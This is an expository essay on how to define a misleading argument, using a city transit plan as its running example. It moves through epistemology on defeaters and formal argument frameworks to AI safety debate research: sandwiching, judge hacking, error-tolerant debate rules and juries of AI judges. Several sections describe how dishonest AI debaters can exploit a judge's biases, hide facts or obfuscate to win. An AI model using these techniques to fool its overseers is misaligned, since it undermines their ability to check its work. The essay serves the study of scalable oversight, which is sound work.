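Aristotle agreed that a speaker can argue for opposite conclusions, but thought the truth had an advantage. He writes in the *Rhetoric* (online at Perseus) that what is true is generally "easier to prove and more likely to persuade". This suggests that the definition can withstand the objection even if critics sometimes reverse true verdicts, as long as they reverse false ones more often.

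The one-reply test would have to change, since a single successful reply would no longer be enough. Under the revised test, an argument would be misleading only if a competent critic reversed the verdict often enough. The false claim about page 143 would then count against the adviser's talk only if critics usually succeeded with claims like it.

Researchers can check for the asymmetry with questions whose answers they know but the judges do not. An arguer defends the right answer in some cases and the wrong one in others, and the judge gives a verdict. A critic then argues against that verdict, and the judge decides again. Some debate experiments have recorded verdicts in a similar way. The researchers then calculate two rates:

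a = the share of right verdicts that the critic reverses

b = the share of wrong verdicts that the critic reverses

With two possible answers, a reversal multiplies by b/a the odds that the original verdict was wrong. The table shows three invented cases, each with 100 verdicts.

| Right verdicts at first | a | b | Reversals away from the truth | Reversals towards the truth | Right verdicts afterwards |
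|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 60% | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| 90 | 20% | 60% | 18 | 6 | 78 |
| 50 | 40% | 40% | 20 | 20 | 50 |

When half the verdicts are right at first and b is three times a, 30 of the 40 reversals correct a mistake. A reversal therefore raises the chance that the original verdict was wrong from 50 to 75 per cent. But when 90 of the 100 verdicts are right at first, the same critic introduces 18 mistakes and corrects only six. A reversal then raises the chance that the original verdict was wrong from 10 to 25 per cent, so that verdict was still probably right. Judges who always adopted the critic's view would become less accurate, even though the critic is more likely to reverse a wrong verdict than a right one.

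The asymmetry reply therefore has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that a reversal is evidence that an argument misled someone, which only requires the chance of reversing a wrong verdict (b) to be greater than the chance of reversing a right one (a). The stronger version is that people do better by following the critic. This also requires more reversals towards the truth than away from it, which depends partly on how often people were right before hearing the critic.

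The conspiracy experiments give mixed support for even the weaker version. Large changes of belief were more often toward the truth, but the average changes in the two directions were about equal. Since participants started out unsure, the first conversation measured how far a model could move an undecided person rather than how often a critic could reverse a settled verdict. The main analysis by Liu and colleagues does not settle the question either, because it estimates a single effect for devices on the truthful and untruthful sides.

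If critics reverse right and wrong verdicts equally often, a reversal is no evidence that the original verdict was wrong. It shows that the official is easy to persuade. The test could still sort arguments by how easily critics reverse the verdicts they lead to, but there would be no reason to call the ones that fail misleading. If critics reversed right verdicts more often than wrong ones, failing the test would count in an argument's favour.

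The definition does not mention the right answer, but the case for using it depends on how critics perform on questions with known answers. Applying it to the transit plan also assumes that critics would do about as well there. That assumption could fail, because critics may find it easiest to prove a point when the answer is known.

Carneades' school sometimes used opposing arguments to recommend suspending judgment, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suspending judgment would be reasonable for an official who had heard both sides, had no other evidence and knew that critics reversed right and wrong verdicts equally often. Reading page 143 of the plan might help her decide, but hearing a third persuasive speaker would not help much.

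## Verdicts that survive further argument

The critic's false claim about page 143 reversed the official's correct verdict because nobody answered it. If the adviser had still been in the room, she could have pointed to the note on page 141 that explains how the forecast avoids counting anyone twice, and the official would have returned to "sound".

One way to repair the definition is to count a reversal against an argument only if the reversal itself withstands reply. For an exchange of three statements, an argument x is then misleading if

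∃y ∀z J(x, y, z) ≠ J(x)

The critic needs a reply, y, that keeps the verdict changed whatever answer, z, the defender gives. This condition excludes the momentary reversals that a skilled enough speaker might achieve against any verdict. Allowing longer exchanges leads to the final-verdict test. Philosophers reached a similar condition in the 1960s while trying to define knowledge.

### Tom Grabit and his mother

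A traditional definition of knowledge as true belief held for good reason fails when the belief is true by luck. Suppose a professor believes that someone in his class owns a Ford because a student called Nogot appears to own one. Nogot does not, but another student does. The professor's belief is true and reasonable, yet he doesn't seem to know it.

Lehrer and Paxson (1969), in *Knowledge*, argued that all knowledge that rests on other beliefs is undefeated justified true belief. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson's "Knowledge"* (2013) sets out their first attempt at defining defeat. A statement q defeats a justification p if q is true and p and q together no longer completely justify the belief. This definition handles the Ford case, because the fact that Nogot owns no Ford removes the professor's reason for the belief.

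The first attempt fails in another case, though. The professor sees a student he knows, Tom Grabit, steal a book from the library. Unknown to him, Tom's mother has said that Tom was not there and that the thief was his twin brother John. She is a pathological liar, and there is no twin. But she did say it, and if the professor learned only that, he would no longer have good reason to think he had seen Tom. The first attempt therefore implies that he doesn't know who took the book, although he saw Tom take it. The mother's testimony is a misleading defeater, a true piece of information that would lead someone to give up a correct belief.

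The official is in the same position as the professor. The adviser's accurate talk corresponds to seeing Tom, the critic's remark to the mother's testimony, and the note on page 141 to the fact that the mother lies. A critic could also have this effect without lying. The remark "Page 143 lists the same commuters in two columns" could be true and still change the official's mind until somebody adds that the forecast uses only one of the columns.

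Lehrer and Paxson's own solution, which does not involve a reply, was to add that q defeats a justification only if the person is completely justified in believing q false. The professor was completely justified in believing that Nogot owned a Ford, so the fact that Nogot didn't own one defeats his justification. He had no reason to believe anything about Mrs Grabit, so her testimony is not a defeater. Applied to arguments, this condition would be too lenient on advisers who mislead by omission. If the adviser never mentions that the builder is bankrupt, and the official has no grounds for any view about the builder's finances, the bankruptcy would not count against the talk.

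### Genuine and misleading defeaters

The philosopher Peter Klein looked instead at how a misleading defeater undermines justification. De Almeida and Fett (2016) explain in *Defeasibility and Gettierization* that, on this view, it always does so through a falsehood. The mother's testimony supports the false claim that a twin took the book, and this false claim conflicts with the professor's belief. A further truth, that she is unreliable and there is no twin, removes the false claim and restores his justification. Klein called such a truth a "defeater-eater".

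John Turri objected that this theory counts too many beliefs as knowledge. In his version of the Ford case, a student has convinced Dr Lamb that he owns the Lamborghini he drives, which belongs to his cousin. She concludes that at least one of her students owns a Lamborghini. Her conclusion is true because another student owns one. The truth about the borrowed car defeats Lamb's reason, but the truth about the other student would support her conclusion again. The theory therefore seems to imply that Lamb knows that one of her students owns a Lamborghini, but she doesn't. De Almeida and Fett reply that the truth about the other student would give Lamb a new justification without restoring the old one.

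The same distinction applies when a defender of the transit plan answers the critic's point about the neighbouring city's cancelled lines. Engineering studies could bring the official back to the verdict "sound", but for a new reason. Evidence that the lines the neighbouring city did build also cost less than planned would restore the official's original reason, and only this evidence would show that the adviser's own argument was good.

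In a puzzle from Richard Feldman, Smith knows that his radio is off. A station is playing a certain song, but Smith could learn this only by switching the radio on, and then he would no longer be justified in believing it was off. The truth about the song therefore seems to defeat his knowledge that the radio is off. De Almeida and Fett answer that we should add this truth to Smith's beliefs and leave the rest unchanged. A live critic can't always introduce a truth without changing something else. If the adviser truthfully says "nobody has objected to this plan", any critic who objects makes the statement false. The judge should therefore be asked about a specific time, for example whether anyone had objected by the time the adviser spoke.

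The larger difficulty is that Klein's account requires somebody to know what is true, for instance that there is no twin. The repaired definition depends only on how the judge responds, so if the critic could not expose a false note on page 141, the adviser's talk would no longer count as misleading, just as if the note were true.

Philosophers disagree about some cases even when they stipulate all the facts. In one of Gilbert Harman's cases, Tom reads a correct newspaper report that a civil rights leader has been assassinated. Everyone around Tom has heard false denials, issued as part of a cover-up, but he has missed them. Harman thought that Tom does not know about the assassination. Klein was unsure, because newspapers might also have repeated Mrs Grabit's story, and he asked whether the number of false reports makes a difference. De Almeida and Fett accept that people may reasonably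 classify such defeaters differently. Philosophers also dispute whether the approach captures knowledge at all. *Os anulabilismos de Klein e de Swain e o problema de Gettier* (2010) presents two cases of luckily true belief and argues that neither has a genuine defeater.

Under the repaired definition, the number of denials matters only through its effect on the judge. A hundred denials fail if one reply explains the cover-up, the judge accepts that reply, and no further argument can change her mind.

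### Arguments that attack arguments

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, John Pollock held that a conclusion is warranted for a person if an "ultimately undefeated" argument from that person's evidence supports it. To apply this, we need a rule for deciding which arguments remain undefeated when some attack others. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) develops a theory of this that ignores the arguments' content and requires only a list of arguments and a record of which attacks which.

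A set of arguments is admissible if it meets two conditions. No member attacks another member, and the set attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. The smallest interesting case is reinstatement, which needs only three arguments:

- a: The plan is sound, because the forecast shows enough passengers.
- b: The forecast counts the same commuters twice.
- c: The note on page 141 shows that it does not.

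Here b attacks a, and c attacks b. The set {a} is not admissible because nothing in it attacks b. The set {b} is not admissible either, because nothing in it attacks c. But {a, c} is admissible, because c reinstates a by attacking b, the only argument against a.

We can get the same result step by step. We first accept every argument that nothing attacks, which here is only c. We then reject whatever the accepted arguments attack, which removes b. That leaves a with no attacker, so we accept it. If somebody adds an argument d, that the note describes an older forecast, we accept d, reject c, accept b and reject a, which reverses all three earlier results. Whether we accept the adviser's argument may therefore depend on the last objection anyone happened to think of.

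Some patterns of attack produce no verdict. Suppose three traffic surveys disagree, and the first gives good grounds for distrusting the second, the second for distrusting the third, and the third for distrusting the first. The step-by-step method cannot begin, because it has to start from a survey that no other survey attacks.

| Pattern of attacks | Admissible sets, apart from the empty set | Result |
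|---|---|---|
| c attacks b, b attacks a | {c} and {a, c} | Accept a and c |
| a and b attack each other | {a} and {b} | Either could stand, but not both |
| a attacks b, b attacks c, c attacks a | None | Nothing stands |

A single argument can also undermine itself. In an example from the encyclopedia, Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink, but his colour vision becomes unreliable near pink elephants. If we conclude that the elephant is pink, we lose our reason for thinking so. Pollock rejects such arguments and does not let them defeat others. He also counts every argument in a group as defeated if each is attacked by an argument in the group and no undefeated argument outside it attacks any of them. On that rule, the official should discard all three traffic surveys.

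### An unlimited future of argument

Crispin Wright's *Realism Pure and Simple* (1994) discusses a much stronger kind of survival, which he calls superassertibility. Roughly, a statement is superassertible if some available state of information supports it and every achievable enlargement of that information would support it too (Edwards 1996, *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*). Superassertibility covers everything that anyone could ever find out, while the final verdict depends on what two particular arguers can say to one judge.

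Wright proposes superassertibility as an account of truth for some subjects. For this to work, a statement must be superassertible exactly when it holds. Smith, in *Superassertibility and the equivalence schema*, argues that Wright's proof of this relies on an unsupported premise. The definition of a misleading argument doesn't require that V be true, so it doesn't need the proof. But Edwards raises a problem that also affects the definition. Many tests can give the wrong result even under ideal conditions, so a false statement might survive every check anyone could make.

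If "final" meant that no argument ever found could change the verdict, nobody could show that a verdict was final. The official would have to wait for every future study of passenger forecasts. Even a game with fixed rules can last too long to finish. Irving and colleagues note that professional Go games very rarely exceed 400 moves, but that other researchers have constructed artificial games of more than 10⁴⁷ moves.

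In practice, V has to come from a debate with stated resources and a limited length, so a better critic next year may reach a different V for the same talk. A finding that the talk was not misleading would mean only that critics with those resources could not show that it was.

### Polling the judge

Irving and colleagues suggest checking whether a debate of limited length has settled by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. By the final statement, further argument should no longer be convincing. They conclude that the method is not working if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side.

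Suppose the official hears six statements, the first from the adviser and the last from the critic. After each one, she states how likely she thinks the plan is to be sound. These figures are invented.

| Statement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate that settles | 85% | 40% | 70% | 60% | 63% | 62% |
| Debate that does not | 85% | 30% | 80% | 25% | 80% | 30% |

In the debate that settles, the last two statements move her by three points and then one point. She ends up leaning towards "sound", and who spoke last hardly matters. In the other debate, the last statement moves her by 50 points. Her verdict is "unsound" only because the critic spoke last, so it is very weak evidence of whether the adviser's talk was misleading.

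Polls reveal failure better than they prove success. The official's opinion may stop changing because the arguers have run out of ideas, even though a better critic would have had more to say. Confidence may also grow for no good reason. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) reports earlier findings that language models in debates become more confident, rather than better calibrated, from round to round. If the judge is a language model, a steady poll could reflect the same tendency.

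Repeated polling might itself make the official reluctant to contradict what she has just said. The researchers could avoid this by stopping the debate at different points for different officials and asking each of them once.

### The verdict "undetermined"

If the only allowed verdicts are "sound" and "unsound", a debate that never settles still produces one of them, and somebody may act on it. The judge would also have to take from the three traffic surveys an answer that none of them supports. Such cases need a third verdict, "undetermined". Irving and colleagues think it important that when debate fails, it fails by leaving the question undetermined, because "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous."

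An arguer who could win by claiming ignorance would always do so, so Irving and colleagues require her to show that the ignorance is justified. In the vacation example, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare with confidence. To defeat this claim, Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that the judge does not regard as offset by some advantage of Alaska that can't be compared with it.

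They also describe a version with a clear procedure. Two agents, Alice and Bob, debate who would win a long game, but their debate allows only 100 moves. Alice claims the game will take more than 100 moves to resolve. They then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within the limit, he has proved that the question was answerable. If he does not, Alice has justified her claim of ignorance. The game still has a winner, so "undetermined" means only that the debate could not settle the question.

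Allowing the verdict "undetermined" changes which arguments are misleading. If V is "undetermined", a talk that convinced the official that the plan was sound, or that it was unsound, misled her, because it left her surer than the full exchange would have. An adviser who said that the evidence was evenly balanced would not have misled her.

A judge could still return "undetermined" too often. Irving and colleagues point out that we would notice if agents pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless. We might miss an agent that should admit ignorance but doesn't, if its opponent cannot win by saying so.

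### A judge who will not move

A verdict may also survive further argument because the judge ignores it. Suppose the official says "sound" whatever the critic tells her. Her answer never changes from one poll to the next, so V is "sound" and no argument for the plan can count as misleading. A conclusive proof that the plan is sound would produce the same record. The result is the same whether she has always been stubborn or a deceiver has made her so.

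Irving and colleagues raise a version of this worry. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may have no argument that works. They suggest giving more weight to people who judge well, and cite research in which cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted how much people's existing beliefs would distort their judgment. They also cite evidence that people score higher on science tests when the instructions focus on knowledge instead of belief. If neither approach is enough, knowing which questions people cannot judge reliably may still help.

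A judge who does listen may still apply the wrong standard. Wright contrasts two standards for claims about a legendary city: whether they fit the legend and whether they describe a real city. A claim could fit the legend however closely it is examined and still describe no real city. Likewise, if the official takes "sound" to mean that the plan follows the city's planning manual, her verdict could survive every objection even though the trains would run empty. In experiments by Giovannelli and Kent, the values assigned to the AI adjudicator determined the overall direction of the debates, so judges with different values might reach different stable verdicts from the same arguments.

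Researchers can check for stubbornness by giving the official a copy of the plan with a serious error planted in it, such as a bridge that stops halfway across the river. If she still calls that plan sound after a critic has pointed out the error, her unchanged verdict on the real plan is no evidence that the adviser's argument was good.

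## The stronger trusted judge as the standard

The tests so far fail when the official ignores every objection. The stronger-judge standard avoids this by comparing her verdict with that of a trusted judge who has more time, knowledge or help, such as an engineer who spends a month on the transit plan.

J(x) is again the official's verdict after the adviser's talk x, and S is the engineer's verdict after his month of study. The standard can be read in two ways.

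Replacement reading: x is misleading if J(x) ≠ S.

Persuasion reading: x is misleading if J(x) ≠ S and the engineer can give an explanation y for which J(x, y) = S.

In each case below, the official says "sound" after the talk and the engineer says "unsound".

| Case | Replacement reading | Persuasion reading |
|---|---|---|
| He shows her the double counting on page 143, and she agrees | Misleading | Misleading |
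| He finds an error in a bridge calculation that she cannot follow | Misleading | Not misleading |
| She ignores whatever he tells her | Misleading | Not misleading |
| He would rather the city spent the money on roads, and she would not | Misleading | Not misleading |

The replacement reading seems right about the bridge and the stubborn official, since in both cases the talk left the official with a mistaken view. It seems wrong about the roads, because the adviser's failure to give the official the engineer's priorities did not by itself mislead her.

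The persuasion reading also needs a rule about whether deferring to an authority counts as being persuaded. The official might believe the engineer about the bridge because he is an engineer. The talk would then count as misleading, but she would have believed him just as readily if he had been wrong. If deference is enough, the persuasion reading gives the same result as the replacement reading whenever she trusts him. If she has to understand his reasons, an adviser's argument won't count as misleading when its error is too technical to explain to her.

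One compromise is to replace her answers with the engineer's only on narrower questions, such as how much weight the bridge can carry and how many people will use the trains. She can then decide by her own priorities whether a plan with those properties is worth building.

### Candidates for the stronger judge

The candidate most like the official is the official herself, with a month to study the plan instead of ten minutes. She keeps her own priorities, but she will still lack an engineer's expertise, and she may spend the month looking for reasons to keep her first verdict. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research questions from the UK government's AI Security Institute, leaves open whether giving people more time to rate AI outputs helps or hurts training. Slower raters produce fewer ratings. The list also says that people should ideally decide quickly on both very hard and very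 easy choices, presumably because extra thought changes little in either case.

A domain expert can follow calculations that the official cannot, but she can't choose the expert by checking the expert's work. UK AISI notes that people can judge whether to trust an expert from surface features, such as tone, confidence and crispness. An adviser who wanted to mislead her could imitate all of these.

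A panel can cover more subjects than one expert, but its verdict may depend on how it votes. Suppose the plan is sound only if both the passenger forecast and the budget are right. One member accepts both, another accepts only the forecast, and the third accepts only the budget. If the panel votes on the forecast and the budget separately, each passes two to one and S is "sound". If it votes directly on the plan, two members reject it and S is "unsound".

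The official could also make the decision herself using trusted tools, such as a program that recounts the passengers or an AI assistant less capable than the adviser. UK AISI asks whether people tend to ignore this kind of help or follow it slavishly. The official is no stronger a judge than before if she ignores the tool, and if she always follows it, the tool is in effect the judge and the city needs to know how reliable it is.

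### Sandwiching

To find out whether any of this help works, researchers need questions on which somebody can grade the result. Ajeya Cotra described a suitable design in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) and called it sandwiching, because the AI model's ability lies between that of two groups of people:

1. Choose a task on which the model could do better than one group of people but not better than a group of experts.
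2. Let the less able group train or question the model without help from the experts.
3. Have the experts grade the result.

In the transit example, officials would question an AI adviser, and engineers who had stayed out of the conversation would grade the officials' verdicts. This is the replacement reading because the engineers do not have to convince the officials.

Bowman and colleagues tried the design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Scalable oversight is the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback on work that people cannot easily judge. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering exam questions from many subjects and questions about long stories they had too little time to read. They did better than both the assistant alone and unaided people. Existing answer keys took the place of the experts.

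Later experiments created the gap in ability in other ways. Michael and colleagues let their debaters read a story that the judge could not see. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no private information, and relied on Claude Opus 4.5, a capable model, knowing more than judges without expertise in the topics. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no domain experts checked them, so the expert standard in this experiment was weak. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training in which a weaker AI judge supervises a stronger model, and notes that this differs in important ways from people overseeing a superhuman system.

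Sandwiching tests oversight methods while experts can still grade the answers. It can't show directly that a method works on questions where the model knows more than every expert.

### Knowing what the adviser knows

A stronger judge needs the relevant facts as well as more ability than the official. Suppose the adviser knows that the builder is bankrupt and doesn't mention it. The engineer checks every calculation but never hears about the bankruptcy, and so calls the plan sound. J(x) and S then agree, so the talk is not misleading under either reading, although the adviser has fooled both the official and the engineer.

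Paul Christiano, in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), set out a condition called ascription universality that rules this out. Roughly, an overseer's beliefs must reflect everything the system under judgment knows. Someone who learned both their opinions on a question would then adopt the overseer's, because the system's would add nothing. We can't read a system's beliefs directly, so Christiano required the condition to hold under any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it.

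Under this condition, whether a judge is strong enough depends on the arguer. The engineer might be a suitable judge of an adviser who knows only the plan, but not of one who has seen the builder's accounts. It is also hard to confirm that a judge meets the condition, because an adviser who is hiding something will not list what she knows.

### Who judges the judge

We need some reason to trust the engineer's verdict. A more senior engineer could check it, but then we would need a reason to trust hers. Eventually we reach the best judge available, and nobody can check whether the adviser has fooled that judge too. The equal-access standard avoids this problem because it does not require anyone more able than the adviser.

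The city could stop the chain by looking at the engineer's record on old plans whose results are now known. This is useful evidence, but the new plan may be harder than the old ones, and a judge who is usually right may still be easy to manipulate. In the detective-story debates, Liu and colleagues found that people tended to name the culprit more accurately when they relied on physical or concrete evidence, but no particular basis for deciding protected them from the rhetorical devices. The groups were small, so this is only weak evidence that a judge can be accurate without being resistant to manipulation.

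In the theory behind debate, the chain ends instead with a trusted procedure that would take too much work to carry out. We could divide "Is the plan sound?" into smaller questions, and divide those again, until each was a question the official could easily answer, such as whether one column of the forecast includes the morning trains. Combining all her answers would give a verdict on the plan. Debate shortens this procedure because she answers only the small question on which the two sides end up disagreeing.

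On this approach, S is the verdict the official would reach if she could answer every small question, so no cleverer person is needed. But a wrong answer to a small question can make the verdict on the whole plan wrong. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) sketch how a developer might argue that an AI system trained through debate is safe to use for AI research. Because wrong answers can have this effect, they list good human input among their main assumptions. They exclude questions that involve value judgments and choose a setting in which a few mistakes would do little damage. Even so, they do not think a developer could currently make this argument strongly.

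### Allowing for errors in unknown places

In a May 2025 post for UK AISI, Geoffrey Irving proposed a way to allow for judge's mistakes that nobody can locate in advance. Debaters can work around predictable mistakes. If the official always misreads one kind of chart, for example, they can avoid showing it to her. For the rest, Irving's proposal assumes that she is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ.

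Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to show that it is false. The debate has an extra rule:

1. Bob chooses a set of questions on which to reject the official's answers.
2. The set may contain at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ.
3. Whenever the debate reaches a question in the set, Bob may replace her answer with any answer he likes.
4. Alice wins only if her argument succeeds anyway.

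If the assumption about ε is correct, Bob can choose the set of exactly those questions the official gets wrong and replace each wrong answer with the right one. An argument that wins whatever Bob does must also win in that case, so it would have convinced a version of the official who made no mistakes, without anyone having to find her mistakes.

Suppose μ consists of 1,000 equally likely questions about the transit plan and ε is 1 per cent, so Bob can overwrite ten answers. If Alice's argument is a chain of 20 steps, he can break it by overwriting one answer. If she has 11 separate lines of evidence, each sufficient alone and none sharing a question with another, he can't break them all. The rule favours arguments with a lot of independent support. It also rejects many correct arguments, including most long proofs, so Alice's failure to win does not show that the plan is unsound.

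Bob can't write down his decision for every possible question, because there are too many. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the question for debate is known. For each small question, Cliff starts from the saved state and says whether to reject the official's answer. Before the debate begins, somebody checks on a sample of questions from μ that Cliff doesn't reject too many answers. Cliff would have to anticipate much of the debate, and Irving does not yet know how to avoid this. The guarantee also assumes that Alice and Bob have unlimited ability, and Irving is less sure what happens when they don't.

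### What ε refers to

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known right answers to compare with human answers. Irving gave two replies.

His first reply was that some answers become more accurate with more resources, for instance when a team of experts spends longer on them. Suppose the official disagrees with such a team on 4 per cent of a sample of yes-or-no questions. If the team is wrong on at most 1 per cent, she is wrong on between 3 and 5 per cent. But this estimate depends on the limit on the team's errors, so we still have to ask who checks the stronger judge. We also need to know μ, which Irving says is hard.

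Irving's other reply was that developers could raise ε until debate stopped making progress, then lower it a little. He admits that this option "isn't amazing". The resulting ε reflects how many errors the method can tolerate, but the official may make more.

Dai also compared the human judge to an imaginary device that can determine whether any computer program will ever stop. Bob could overwrite all the device's answers relevant to the disputed program, because they are a tiny fraction of its answers about all programs. Dai was not sure how relevant the comparison was, but the transit example has the same problem. If μ covers 100,000 questions about city government, of which 1,000 concern the plan, an ε of 1 per cent lets Bob overwrite every answer about the plan, and Alice cannot win however good her argument is.

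A narrower μ would give Bob less power but would also make the assumption about the official harder to justify. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from the questions trained debaters would put to them, which may be very strange. An official who is wrong on only 1 per cent of normal questions could be wrong on every question a skilled debater chooses to ask.

If μ is the normal distribution, Bob may be able to overwrite all of these strange questions, which is safe but makes the debate useless. If μ is the distribution that the debaters produce, the official must be reliable on the strange questions, and her record on ordinary questions is weak evidence that she is. Developers could collect the strange questions by watching the trained debaters, but they would still have to assume that she answers most of them correctly.

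Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that a person's error rate rises when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and that manipulation pushes the errors in a particular direction. Bob's rule covers errors in any direction, as long as there are few enough of them. But researchers who measured ε on a rested official whom nobody was trying to fool would probably set it too low.

### Judge hacking and juries

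In judge hacking, an arguer learns to win by exploiting the judge's biases. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes this as the default outcome of debate training with current models, unless developers restrict the players. Learning to get a judge to adopt a correct solution appears much harder than learning to exploit the judge's blind spots. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that earlier theory mostly analysed a single game with a known judge and ignored training. The paper shows that debate is not always the best way to learn from a judge, and considers judges who sometimes err.

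Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, show that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

The usual argument for juries is Condorcet's jury theorem. If jurors decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the jury grows. If each is more likely to be wrong, the vote becomes less reliable. In the invented figures below, each juror is right 80 per cent of the time on ordinary questions and 20 per cent on trap questions, which exploit a bias that all the jurors share.

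| Jurors | Right on ordinary questions | Right on trap questions | Right overall if one question in ten is a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 74% |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| 7 | 97% | 3% | 87% |

A larger jury is right more often overall, but it is easier to fool. An arguer who always finds a trap question fools one juror 80 per cent of the time and a jury of seven 97 per cent of the time. Reporting only overall accuracy would hide this weakness.

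Diversity helps if different questions trap different jurors. If each trap works on only two of the seven, and the other five are still right 80 per cent of the time, the jury is right 81 per cent of the time on trap questions instead of 3 per cent. Seven copies of one AI model would probably fall for most of the same traps. Carro and colleagues found that majority votes by copies of one model preserved the majority's error, as Voudouris and co-authors had predicted.

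A jury may also contain a broken or corrupt member, who can shift an ordinary average by any amount. If six judges give the plan a score of 6 and the seventh gives it 600, the average is about 91. The median, a simple robust estimate, is still 6. *RoPoLL*, a method for combining scores from several AI judges, also uses a robust estimate and tolerates corruption in up to half of the jury. It would not help against a trick that fools most of the jurors.

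Carro and colleagues take open questions from Voudouris and co-authors, including whether jurors should discuss the case, how much weight their confidence should carry, and whether juries should mix people with AI models. Voudouris and co-authors also consider it crucial that a jury can withstand the worst claims an adversary could find. Carro and colleagues assigned the debaters fixed statements to defend, so their experiments measured average performance. A test of the worst case would have to let debaters search for the claims most likely to fool that particular jury.

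## The equally informed opponent as the standard

The equal-access standard replaces the engineer with an opponent who has everything the adviser has, while the official remains the judge. The final verdict V now comes from a debate between the adviser and this opponent, and the final-verdict test applies as before.

Equal access covers five things:

1. Facts: the opponent has seen whatever the adviser has seen, and either of them can show it to the judge.
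2. Computation: the opponent has the same ability and the same time to think.
3. Private reasoning: the opponent can see how the adviser arrived at her argument, including what she chose to leave out.
4. Speaking time: both sides may say equally much.
5. Order of speech: neither side gains from when it speaks.

### What fails when access is unequal

Suppose the adviser tosses a coin, looks at it under her hand and tells the official that it landed heads. An opponent who has not seen the coin can only say that she might be lying, and he could say the same if she were honest. Even if he looks under her hand and says "tails", the official has two contradictory reports and no way to choose between them. Irving and colleagues use a coin that nobody ever reveals as their example of a question that two agents cannot usefully debate. The judge has to see some of the evidence, and the arguers must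 be unable to fake what they show. The transit plan meets this condition because either side can open it at page 143. The builder's accounts fail it if only the adviser has them, as does a study whose author keeps the raw data private.

An opponent with the same documents but less ability, or less time to study them, may miss the error. AI developers can match the two sides by using two copies of one model, whereas the city would have to find a critic as good as the adviser. Even a perfect match may not be enough. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) explains that a dishonest arguer can sometimes, with little computation, force an honest opponent to solve a problem too hard for any practical computer.

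Two people can also know the same facts while only one of them knows which fact matters. If the adviser deliberately hid the double counting on page 143, the opponent has to search 200 pages for an error the adviser could point to at once. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each AI agent see the other's activations (the numbers computed inside its network) from earlier turns. They expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, but perhaps not to refute, because the opponent would still have to convince the judge. With human arguers, the nearest equivalent would be to give the opponent the adviser's notes and emails.

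Speaking time matters because a claim often takes longer to refute than to make. If the adviser makes 20 claims in ten minutes, an opponent with ten minutes has 30 seconds for each. Equal time is fair only if the judge does not hold unanswered claims against the opponent. Competitive debating penalises a side for leaving arguments unanswered, which is one reason Irving and colleagues think judges may need explicit instructions not to do so.

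The adviser also needs time to reply. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a trial in which the parties can hide evidence but cannot invent it. Cross-examination sometimes exposes a party who hid something and sometimes makes an honest party look dishonest. If the cross-examined party cannot answer, cross-examination leaves the total number of errors for a given body of evidence unchanged, but turns some errors in that party's favour into errors against it. Evidence is then less likely to win the case, so the parties gather less of it and verdicts get worse. Letting the party's own lawyer ask further questions reduces errors for any given evidence, although the parties still have less reason to gather evidence. This result favours the final-verdict test over the one-reply test, which gives the critic the last word.

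The order of speech can decide a close debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports a significant advantage for the second speaker when AI models take turns. In Go, the player who moves second gets 6.5 extra points to compensate for going second. Irving and colleagues say that debate could use a similar correction if judges gave scores, but they are unsure how to ask people for them.

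### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

Equal access makes the debate fair, but a liar might still win a fair debate half the time. Irving and colleagues therefore rest their proposal on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question.

One reason to believe the claim is that a lie has to be consistent with everything else the judge can check. In a game that Irving and colleagues built for people, two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. The players can say anything and draw rectangles to mark parts of the picture, but each may reveal only one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue that the animal is a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also be green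 at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each reply commits Bob to another claim about the picture, until they disagree about a single pixel and Alice reveals it. The honest player usually won in informal trials, but the researchers left formal experiments for later.

"Harder" could mean that every lie has some refutation, which may depend in a complicated way on the liar's strategy. It could also mean that one honest way of arguing defeats every lie. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents rules with the second property, under which playing honestly and correctly is each side's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other side does. The earlier rules by Brown-Cohen and colleagues guaranteed only that every dishonest strategy has a winning reply, and only on average over many questions. A guarantee on average is of limited use to the official, who has one plan to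 judge.

A debater that defends a false statement is also not necessarily lying, because it may believe the statement. To distinguish lying from sincere argument, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* measured what models believed about subjective questions before they debated. The models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, but their arguments against their own beliefs were rated higher in quality in paired comparisons.

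### Counting primes by halving the range

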